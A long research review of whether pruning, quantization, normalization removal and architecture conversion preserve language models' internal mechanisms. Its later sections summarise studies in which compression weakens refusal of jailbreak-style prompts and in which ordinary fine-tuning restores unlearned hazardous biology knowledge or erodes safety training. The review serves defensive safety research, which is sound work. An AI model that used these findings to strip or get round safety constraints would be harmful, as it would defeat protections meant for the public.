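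Suppose the vector has a length of 10 and leads to logits of 4 and 0 for two tokens, so the first has a probability of 98.2%. A confidence neuron adds a vector of length 7.5 at right angles to it, in a direction that the final map ignores. The total length is now 12.5, so normalization shrinks the logits to 3.2 and 0, and the first token's probability falls to 96.1%. If the scale is fixed, the logits stay at 4 and 0 whatever the neuron adds in that direction.

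The same three neurons were the strongest confidence neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium, the fine-tuned control and the model without normalization, and their weights stayed large. Disabling them by replacing their values with averages lowered the entropy of the original model's predictions by more than 3% but changed its loss by only 0.1%. The effect was smaller in the control and absent in the model without normalization. Someone who compared only the weights would have wrongly concluded that the mechanism had survived.

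Entropy fell from 2.86 in the original Medium model to 2.53 in the edited one, and calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, rose from 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the original's calibration error as 0.0019, but its interval of 0.018 to 0.020 implies 0.019.) The confidence neurons probably explain only part of the change, since disabling the top three in the original model lowered entropy by about 0.09, compared with the full drop of 0.33. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the attention and feed-forward parts also work poorly with inputs of varying size.

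Some of the overconfidence may come from the extra training. For GPT-2 XL, the fine-tuned control makes it possible to check:

| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned, normalization kept | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned, normalization removed | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.025 |

Fine-tuning alone lowered the entropy more than fine-tuning with the edit did, so comparing the edited model only with the original would have made the edit look responsible for the fall. The slightly worse calibration seems to come from the edit. Without the same figures for the Medium control, we can't tell how much of the much larger change in the Medium model has the same cause.

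Removing normalization left the confidence neurons in place but without their effect, and it also changed the first token's vector. In GPT-2 Medium with normalization, attention in an early layer lengthens this vector from about 500 to 3,600. Without normalization, its length stays between about 300 and 500 throughout. The fine-tuned control kept the long vector, so the extra training did not cause the change, which also occurred in runs without the auxiliary loss that evens out token sizes. Researchers had linked the long vector to the heavy attention that many heads give the first token. Yet this attention mostly survived without its supposed cause, as the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%.

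### A mean loss of 130

On the Pile, a varied collection of text, the XL model without normalization had a mean loss of 130.2, compared with 2.44 for the original and 2.47 for the fine-tuned control. Its median loss per token was 1.09, only slightly above the original's 1.01. Three of the 10,000 sequences caused almost all of the difference in the mean. Each sequence has about 1,000 tokens, so the loss in those three must have averaged more than 400,000 per token, and it reached 5 million on some tokens. For comparison, a model that gives the correct token a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8 on that token.

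The failures began at characters such as tabs and page breaks, which don't occur in the text that Baroni and colleagues used for the removal. In a passage of program code, the loss was about 30 at the first tabs, rose into the hundreds a few lines later, and then passed a million. Unlike normalization, a fixed scale doesn't limit how large the logits can become, so one oversized vector can probably lead to others later in the text.

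The researchers also tested the models on a version of the Pile that excluded every sequence containing a token missing from the training text. Such sequences are the kind of input that breaks the XL model, and without them its loss was only 0.017 above the control's.

### What compressed networks forget

Rare failures also occur in pruned networks. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 image classifiers at each of several sparsities with 30 unpruned ones. The weights were removed gradually during training, using Zhu and Gupta's method. For each image in the ImageNet test set, the researchers checked whether the most common prediction differed between the pruned and unpruned networks. They also looked for classes whose accuracy had changed significantly more or less than the average.

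| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes affected (of 1,000) | Images affected (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

Some of these changes are due to chance. The significance test would flag about 50 classes even if pruning had no effect. Rounding the weights to 16 bits, which lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points, affected 58 classes and 2,019 images. The results at 30% sparsity are therefore hard to distinguish from random variation. At 50%, the effect on classes is clear, and at 90%, the effect on both classes and images is unmistakable.

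The affected images were difficult even for an unpruned network, which classified about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. When 85 people examined a sample, they found that 44% of the affected images required telling very similar classes apart, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. But 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, so part of this "forgetting" is a different guess about an unclear picture. The pruned networks were also more sensitive to corruptions such as blur and noise. A gradual schedule evidently did not prevent these losses, though Hooker and colleagues had no abruptly pruned networks for comparison.

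In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) seem to have found the opposite pattern in language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on three models before and after pruning and looked for matching features. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights of Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, 76% of the rarest fifth of features still had a match, but only 15% of the most common fifth did.

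However, a rare example need not depend on rare features, since an unusual photograph may combine many common features in an unusual way. The matching method is also fragile, since autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts shared fewer than 4% of their features. Features with a close match affected the model's output no more than features without one. This model had not recovered either, because its perplexity had risen from 64 to 333 and no retraining followed.

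### Do known circuits survive?

The clearest test is to follow a mechanism that researchers understood before the edit. GPT-2 Small has a well-studied circuit of 26 attention heads that completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom were in the park, and Tom threw a ball to" with "Anna". Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of the model's feed-forward neurons but left every attention head in place. Accuracy on such sentences fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. One head that normally copies the correct name now put 65% of its attention on the wrong name and 5% on the right one.

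Perplexity was a poor measure of this damage. It rose from 11.5 to 74.6, whereas removing 30% of the heads at random raised it to 140.1 but left accuracy at 36.4%. These results show that a circuit can keep all its heads and still produce the wrong answer, because the heads depend on what other parts of the model write to the residual stream. Neither model had recovery training, so we can't tell from them what happens to the circuit once the loss has recovered.

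Rounding a model's weights can change its internal features without clearly raising perplexity. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B and used a fixed sparse autoencoder to compare the features before and after. A feature counted as surviving if its activity after rounding correlated above 0.9 with its original activity on the same text. With 7-bit weights, perplexity fell by 5.6%, yet 18.7% of the features did not survive. With 6-bit weights, perplexity rose by 4% by one measure and fell by another, and 48.7% did not survive.

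All of those features still had a correlation of at least 0.5, and the average over all features at 6 bits was 0.89, just under the cut-off. The model may still use a slightly changed feature in the same way. The apparent improvement in perplexity is probably not real, because perplexity changed erratically, rising by 2.6% with 8-bit weights and then falling with the coarser 7-bit ones. Still, a finding about a particular feature may not carry over to the rounded model, especially if the feature was weak before rounding. Only 5% of the quarter of features with the lowest peak activity survived 6-bit rounding, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest.

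The best evidence on a larger structural change comes from models converted to diffusion. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B with the diffusion models that other developers had made from them, Dream and DiffuLLaMA. For each pair and task, they selected 500 examples that both models solved, then estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the answer. Their overlap scores imply that the two models in a pair shared roughly the following numbers of their 1,000 most important connections:

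| Task | Qwen2.5 and Dream | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 320 | 160 |
| Naming a year later than a given one | 450 | 100 |
| Filling a gap in a text | 370 | 35 |
| Combining numbers to reach a target | 16 | 60 |

Both models in each pair answered all these examples correctly, so the differences don't come from one of them failing. In the last two tasks, which require looking ahead or using text on both sides, the important connections also moved to much earlier layers. For the number puzzle, the centre of activity moved from around layer 17 to layer 5 in both pairs.

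Kong and colleagues used an approximate method to rank connections and did not include ordinary models with the same amount of extra training. They attribute the differences to the whole conversion, including its new data, rather than to the change in attention alone. Even with these limits, a correct answer from a converted model is weak evidence that the model reached it the same way as before conversion.

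### Replaced or only covered up?

A mechanism that no longer affects the output may still be present. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They used small transformers whose abilities they knew, in some cases because they had written a simple program directly into the weights. They took a network that could count one letter, say *a*, and fine-tuned it to count another, say *b*.

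In some of the training data, the difference between the numbers of *a*s and *b*s was always the same. If every string has three more *b*s than *a*s, a network learning to count *b*s can keep counting *a*s and add 3. This works on those strings, but on a string with four of each it gives 7 instead of 4. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. They found that fine-tuning usually left the old ability in place and added a wrapper, often in a few weights or neurons. Removing those weights or neurons could expose the old ability, and fine-tuning on data that required it revived it within a few steps. They found supporting evidence in language models trained on children's stories.

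*TuCo* (2025), a method for measuring how much fine-tuning contributes to each response, also treats fine-tuning as adding new circuits to the existing ones, but it assumes this rather than showing it.

Fine-tuning leaves every part of a network in place, while a structural edit may remove a part that the old mechanism needs. The confidence neurons are an intermediate case because their weights survived but the final normalization layer they relied on was removed. Restoring that layer might make them work again, although the rest of the network has adapted to its absence. The speed of revival could be a useful test for other mechanisms, since an ability that returns after a few training steps probably wasn't relearned from scratch.

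### Why connected networks can compute differently

It might seem that an edited network must work like the original if a path of low loss connects them. A network with two weights shows why this doesn't follow. Let its output be

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and suppose that in all the training data, x₁ and x₂ both equal the correct answer. Any weights that add up to 1 give a loss of 0, so there is no barrier on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the first network uses only x₁ and the second only x₂. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, their outputs are 1 and 0.

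In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) tested a similar situation with image classifiers. They added a small box to each photograph, whose position revealed the correct category, so a network could use either the box or the object to classify the photograph. They call two networks mechanistically similar if both still perform as well under the same changes to the input. Networks that relied on the box were not linearly connected to networks that relied on the object, but the researchers easily found a curved path of low loss between them.

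They conjecture that an error barrier on the straight line between two networks, after allowing for reordered neurons, means that the networks use different mechanisms. The absence of a barrier doesn't guarantee that the mechanisms match, and they mention linear models like the one above as an exception.

Their fine-tuning experiment shows how misleading a normal test can be. They trained a network on images, 60% of which had the box, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with a method that creates a barrier between the new weights and the old ones; guessing would score 10%.

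| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box in the right position, random photograph | 83.4% | 8.8% |

The two networks look equally good on images without a box. The other tests show that the network still relied on the box after ordinary fine-tuning, while the alternative nearly eliminated that reliance. Finding out which mechanism survived a structural edit therefore requires testing inputs on which the possible mechanisms would give different answers.

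Connected steps can also add up to a large change. A possible example is Paul and colleagues' chain of pruned ImageNet networks, which had no barrier between neighbours but had one between the two ends. If the conjecture of Lubana and colleagues applies to pruned networks, the mechanisms changed along the chain even though no barrier appeared at any single step. The comparison with retrofitting is loose because Paul and colleagues rewound the weights after each cut.

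### Would a slower edit preserve more?

Removing a part gradually cannot preserve a mechanism that depends on it. Confidence neurons act through a normalization layer that responds to the length of the vector, so they would lose this effect however slowly the layer was removed.

Gradual editing might preserve other mechanisms better than abrupt editing, because small steps keep the weights closer to the moving minimum and so make training less likely to build new routes through the network. But a slow schedule may also involve more training, and the fine-tuned control shows that training alone can weaken a mechanism. None of the studies discussed here compares the mechanisms of gradually and abruptly edited networks at the same final loss. Baroni and colleagues released models made layer by layer, Hooker and colleagues pruned only gradually, and the circuit study by Faumi and Sumanathilaka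 used single cuts without retraining.

GPT-2 Small would be a good model for a direct test, because removing the feed-forward normalization from all layers at once sometimes works. One group of runs could remove it that way, and another could remove it layer by layer. Both would keep the remaining normalization. A third group would train without any edit. All three would use the same text and number of steps, with equally careful tuning of the learning rate.

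The researchers would then compare saved versions whose losses differed by no more than about 0.002, roughly the random variation that Kanavalau and colleagues found between small models. They could disable each of the 26 heads in the name circuit and check whether it still affected the answer as it did in the original. They could also compare calibration, predictions for individual tokens and the worst losses on unusual text. The unedited group would show how much these measurements change through training alone. If the gradually edited models stayed closer to the original by more than the variation between runs, the schedule would have protected their mechanisms.

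A harder version would remove 30% of the feed-forward neurons, either in one cut or in several, and then retrain. This would show whether the heads that had started attending to the wrong name return to the correct one, or whether the network produces the answer by a different mechanism. Another group could be retrained with self-distillation, which trains the network to match the original's outputs but lets it compute them differently.

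Checks of this kind could also run during an edit. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a procedure that accepts a cut only if the model keeps both a chosen behaviour and its general language performance on held-out data, and otherwise restores the previous state. The procedure is designed to shrink the circuit behind a behaviour, so it protects the model's behaviour but not the mechanism that produces it. To protect a mechanism, the check would also have to measure the effects of particular heads or neurons.

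### Using the edited model as a stand-in

Baroni and colleagues suggest studying their models as substitutes for the original GPT-2, with caution because the internals are similar but not identical. The caution needed depends on the question. A finding about how a particular head locates a name might carry over to the original, but findings about confidence, the size of the first token's vector or the response to unfamiliar characters probably will not.

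The edited model is most useful as a source of hypotheses about the original. For example, a researcher could disable in the original GPT-2 the nine heads that matter most for repeated sequences in Draye and colleagues' sparse version, then check whether the ability suffers. This is much less work than searching the whole original model. A weak effect would be inconclusive, because self-repair can hide part of a head's contribution. Running the same test on a fine-tuned control would also help. If the control differs from the original in the same way as the edited model does, the extra training is the likely cause.

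If people use the edited model itself, it no longer matters whether the original worked the same way, because whatever researchers learn about the edited model's mechanisms applies directly to the model in use. But the edited model then has to be reliable, and a low average loss on filtered text would not have revealed the three sequences on which GPT-2 XL failed.

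## What does this imply for adding safety constraints to a pretrained model?

Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary text, so average loss on that text can easily miss a change in how a model handles them. This matters when a structural edit made for speed or readability may weaken a model's existing safety behavior, and when a developer wants to add a new constraint after pretraining. Researchers have measured this weakening many times, mostly in compressed models. There is very little direct evidence on whether a new constraint does less harm when it is added gradually.

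### Refusal, truthfulness and bias after compression

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six language models with up to 7 billion weights, in 51 combinations of model and number format. In ten combinations, refusal of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same or rose. The largest fall came from rounding the weights of a small Llama 3.2 model to 4 bits with GPTQ, a common method that uses sample text to decide how to round. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points in all six models, so low precision doesn't necessarily cause such a fall.

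von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, compared pruning, rounding and distillation on more than 40 datasets. These are some of their results, as percentages of the original model's score:

| Model and change | Knowledge | Safety | Truthfulness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, half of the weights removed with SparseGPT | 86 | 101 | 92 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rounded to 4 bits with GPTQ | 100 | 84 | 93 | 77 |
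| Llama-3.1-8B, narrowed to half its size, then distilled | 95 | 84 | 54 | 75 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, half of the weights removed with SparseGPT | 93 | 78 | 97 | 67 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, rounded to 4 bits with GPTQ | 99 | 87 | 94 | 72 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, shrunk by 43% and distilled | 92 | 72 | 96 | 124 |

Across all 17 combinations of model and method, the correlation between retained ability and retained safety was −0.04. A high safety score can be misleading. When SparseGPT had to remove exactly two of every four neighbouring weights, Qwen's reasoning fell to 47% of its original level, compared with 76% when SparseGPT could choose weights freely, yet its safety score was higher, at 92%. Perhaps the weaker model was less able to give a usable harmful answer. The score also combines resistance to misuse with willingness to answer harmless requests that look dangerous, so a gain in one can hide a loss in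 the other.

Averages hide changes in bias too. According to *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), three chat models rounded to 3 bits gave stereotyped answers to 6–21% of the test questions they had answered without bias before rounding. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study of 50 rounded models in which up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, while average bias scores moved by less than 2%.

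### Is a small change a safe one?

Much of the argument for gradual schedules is that they keep each change small. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested whether the size of a change determines its effect on refusal. On 400 prompts designed to get around refusal, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% at full precision and 34.8% after rounding to 4 bits. The rounded model also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

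Kaya then shuffled the rounding errors among the weights or replaced them with random noise of the same size. On average, these changes had almost no effect. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed their effect, and scaling them changed behavior roughly in proportion. With errors half as large, the likelihood the model assigned to ordinary replies was almost unchanged, but its compliance rate on the prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points.

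If this proportionality holds for other edits, ten steps of a tenth the size add up to the same shift in refusal as one full step. A gradual schedule would then protect refusal only if the training between steps corrected it. (In this case the shift was towards more refusal, but in Kadadekar's ten cases it went the other way.)

The evidence is much thinner for architecture conversion. None of the conversion studies discussed here measured refusal before and after replacing a chat model's attention, but *Stuck on "A"* (Bao, 2026) shows that conversion can damage a behavior that rarely comes up in ordinary text. Bao replaced 21 of the 28 attention layers in Qwen3-0.6B-Base with linear attention and distilled the result on general text until its loss was only 0.128 above the original's. The converted model still scored only 28.8% on a Chinese multiple-choice exam, compared with 50.6% for the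 original and 25% for guessing. In a separate test, it chose option A 81% of the time, whichever option was correct. Another 1,000 training steps, mostly on questions in the right format, raised the exam score to 41.3%.

Refusal could fail in a similar way, but Bao started from a base model, which had no chat training to lose. Context compressors offer a closer case. They condense a long input into a few internal vectors before the language model reads it. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) reports that compressors trained only to preserve meaning lowered refusal rates by moving harmful requests away from the internal direction that the model uses for refusing. Preserving that direction does not always preserve refusal. In the rounded models that Kadadekar examined, its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.97, even where refusal had collapsed.

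### Adding safety to the repair

Several methods give the repair an explicit safety target. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, rounded both the weights and the internal values of chat models to 4 bits. Before rounding, they adjusted the layers to minimise

divergence from the chat model − 0.75 · divergence from the pretrained model

The first term covers the chat model's most likely tokens. The second covers the tokens whose probabilities changed most during chat training, and it pushes the rounded model away from its behavior before safety training. The method needs both earlier versions of the model but no special safety data.

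On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6% before rounding, 57.5% with the best standard method and 60.1% with the new target. The new target recovered about half of the loss, and general ability was slightly higher than with the standard method. The benefit was smaller for Qwen2-7B, which scored 69.4% before rounding, 66.5% with the standard method and 66.8% with the new target. Choosing the safer option in a test is easier than refusing a cleverly worded request, so these scores may not predict refusal.

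Safety targets have helped with other edits too. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) accounts for bias when selecting weights to prune. In all three model families tested, its models gave fewer unsafe responses than those pruned with ordinary SparseGPT. In the context-compression study, adding refusal-related signals to the compressed input restored refusal without giving up the compression. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) describes restoring the pruned neurons that matter most for safety in models that read images and text.

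None of these studies mixes refusal examples into a long recovery run after removing layers or replacing attention. That would be the most useful experiment for retrofitting. It should also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a model can score well on refusal by refusing too much.

### Tightening a constraint during training

The most common way to build a limit on harmful answers into training uses a multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from a formulation called Safe RLHF, in which one model scores answers for helpfulness and another for harm. Training maximises

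helpfulness − λ · (harm − budget)

where the budget is the highest average harm allowed. The multiplier λ works like the one that Draye and colleagues used to limit the loss while they removed attention connections. It rises while average harm is above the budget and falls while harm is below it.

The multiplier gradually changes how strongly training penalizes exceeding the budget, but the budget itself is fixed at its final value from the first step. A gradual constraint would lower the budget over time, for instance from 0.15 to 0.05 over 1,000 steps. None of the studies discussed here compares the two approaches.

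Multipliers may also be unreliable. Their pressure eases whenever the model is within its budget, so harm can rise again and training can oscillate. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes updates that dampen the oscillation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that a multiplier doesn't guarantee that the model meets the limit, and replaces it with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. Both approaches limit average harm, so a budget of 1% allows ten harmful answers in 1,000, even if all ten concern the same dangerous subject.

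How much ability the model loses depends on what the constraint protects. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) constrains the model's other behavior rather than its safety, using multipliers to keep that behavior within a set tolerance while improving safety. A tighter tolerance preserves more of the other behavior but limits how much safety can recover.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports results for PDU, a method that removes hazardous knowledge while a multiplier limits the loss on general web text. PDU lowered the score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion weights, from 83.2% to 47.8% on WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of hazardous biology knowledge. The model's score on the general MMLU exam fell only from 82.4% to 78.2%, but its score on school mathematics fell from 85.8% to 67.7%. Limiting the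 loss on web text evidently did little to preserve the model's mathematical ability.

### Confining a capability to removable parts

Jin, Ma and colleagues also developed REX, which moves hazardous knowledge into parts of the model that a developer can delete. It works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small feed-forward networks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them, such as 8 of 256 in Qwen3.5.

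REX finds the eight experts per layer that hazardous text uses most relative to general text, and adds a copy of each. It then scales down the originals, by half for biology in Qwen3.5. During further training, hazardous text can change the new experts but not the old ones. General text changes only the old experts, with the new ones switched off. Extra losses train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep other text away from them. The developer can then delete the new experts for the public version and keep them for authorised users.

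Deleting the experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score only to 62.9%, so the rest of the model still held much of the knowledge. An unlearning step, which adjusts the remaining weights to disrupt hazardous knowledge, then lowered the score to 32.4%. The next table shows the results after the researchers fine-tuned several versions on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, leaving out the life-science data.

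| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| PDU | 47.8% | 81.8% | 81.4% |
| REX's unlearning step alone | 41.6% | 78.8% | 82.0% |
| REX, fine-tuned without the new experts | 32.4% | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts, which were then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% | 78.7% |

REX kept more of the knowledge out than the other methods did, but only a developer who still has the deleted experts can get the best result. Fine-tuning the public version is closer to the case in the fourth row, where more than half of the lost score came back.

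The model also lost more ability than the headline figure shows. Its MMLU score fell by 5.2 points compared with the original model, from 82.4% to 77.2%. Jin and colleagues report a change of less than 3 points, which covers only the deletion step. Across the three models they tested, biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall.

REX moves the knowledge gradually, over many training steps, but it weakens the original experts in a single step, and removing the new experts also weakens the model in a single step. The researchers write that setting the original experts to zero would severely damage general ability, but they report no test of this. In another model, deleting eight randomly chosen experts per layer lowered the MMLU score by less than a point. That result doesn't refute the claim, because REX doesn't choose experts at random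 and deleting an expert lets the router choose another, but it does show that a direct comparison would be worthwhile.

Knowledge can be removed more cleanly if it is confined to separate weights from the beginning of training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 50 million to 5 billion weights with a separate module for each sensitive subject. Switching off a module gave nearly the same result as never training on its subject. In a small test on children's stories, the modular models' general performance matched that of an ordinary model trained with 94% as much computation, compared with 96% for models trained on filtered data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) confined biology to removable weights in a 254-million-weight model, which made learning everything else about 6% less efficient. In both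 studies, the missing knowledge was harder to restore than after unlearning. But neither method works on a model whose knowledge of the subject is already spread through all its weights.

### Concepts that people can inspect or change

Another kind of constraint passes the model's computation through units with known meanings. *Safe Transformer* (2026) adds a safety bit to Llama-3.2-1B that people can read or set. The edited model complied with none of the dangerous questions in one collection, while a control fine-tuned on helpful answers complied with 14.25%. On a harder collection, the rates were 6.4% and 10.05%. The control apparently saw no examples of refusal, so the difference may come from the training data rather than the bit. *Safe Transformer* describes the edited model's remaining general ability as reasonable, which is a weaker claim than saying the edit preserved it.

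*Concept Layers* (2025) describes a lighter edit that projects a model's internal values onto named concepts without adding learned weights. It reports that the edited model maintains its performance and its agreement with the original. Steerling-8B, at the other extreme, had its concepts from the start. Its developers alternated ordinary training with phases in which they injected a concept and trained the model to express it, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

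None of these studies compares introducing the concepts gradually with introducing them all at once. Researchers could easily make this comparison by varying the number of steps over which a gate closes.

### Does the argument from pruning carry over?

The argument for adding safety constraints gradually is that a large, sudden constraint would push a model away from the weights that give it its abilities, whereas small steps would let the model adapt during training and keep most of those abilities. This is plausible for constraints that change much of the computation, such as a narrow concept bottleneck, but less convincing for refusal. Wee and colleagues note that a pretrained model and its chat version give nearly the same probabilities for most tokens, so adding refusal may be a small edit. For moderate edits in pruning experiments, a single step with good recovery training often worked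 better than gradual pruning.

The argument also assumes that training between steps restores the behaviors that matter. Suppose one token in 10,000 of the recovery text depends on whether the model refuses, and an edit raises the loss on those tokens by 5, making the right token about 150 times less likely. The average loss would rise by only 0.0005, which is less than the random variation of at least 0.001 that Kanavalau and colleagues found between small models trained the same way. Recovery training on this text would do little to protect refusal, and the final loss wouldn't reveal the damage. Self-distillation on the same text has this weakness too, because it compares the original and edited models only on that text.

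Finally, a constraint has to last through later training. If a path of low loss leads from the unconstrained model to the constrained one, later training may follow it back without crossing a loss barrier. Adding the constraint gradually, which protects the model's abilities, could therefore also make the constraint easier to lose. This is a hypothesis, since none of these studies measured how long gradually and abruptly imposed constraints survive.

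Ordinary training can weaken safety constraints. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that safety declines when a model is later trained on mathematics and code, and avoids this by training separate experts. How a model learned safety also affects how much it loses. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a small model learned safety from a teacher that had been made safe after pretraining. It complied with 1.78% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 15.82% after. A similar model, which trained on its own answers with a teacher that had learned safety during pretraining, complied with 5.16% after fine-tuning. The loss isn't always permanent. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) found that training a model to reason can leave its safety mechanisms in place but inactive, and that further training can reactivate them.

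A direct test would train copies of one chat model under the same constraint, applying it at full strength from the first step in some copies and slowly lowering the budget in others. Both groups would need the same data, the same number of steps and equally careful tuning. Researchers could then take copies that give harmful answers at the same rate and compare their general ability and how often they refuse harmless requests. They could repeat the tests after fine-tuning all the copies identically on ordinary data. If the gradual copies kept more ability but lost the constraint sooner, a slower schedule would be a poor choice for any model that others will train further.
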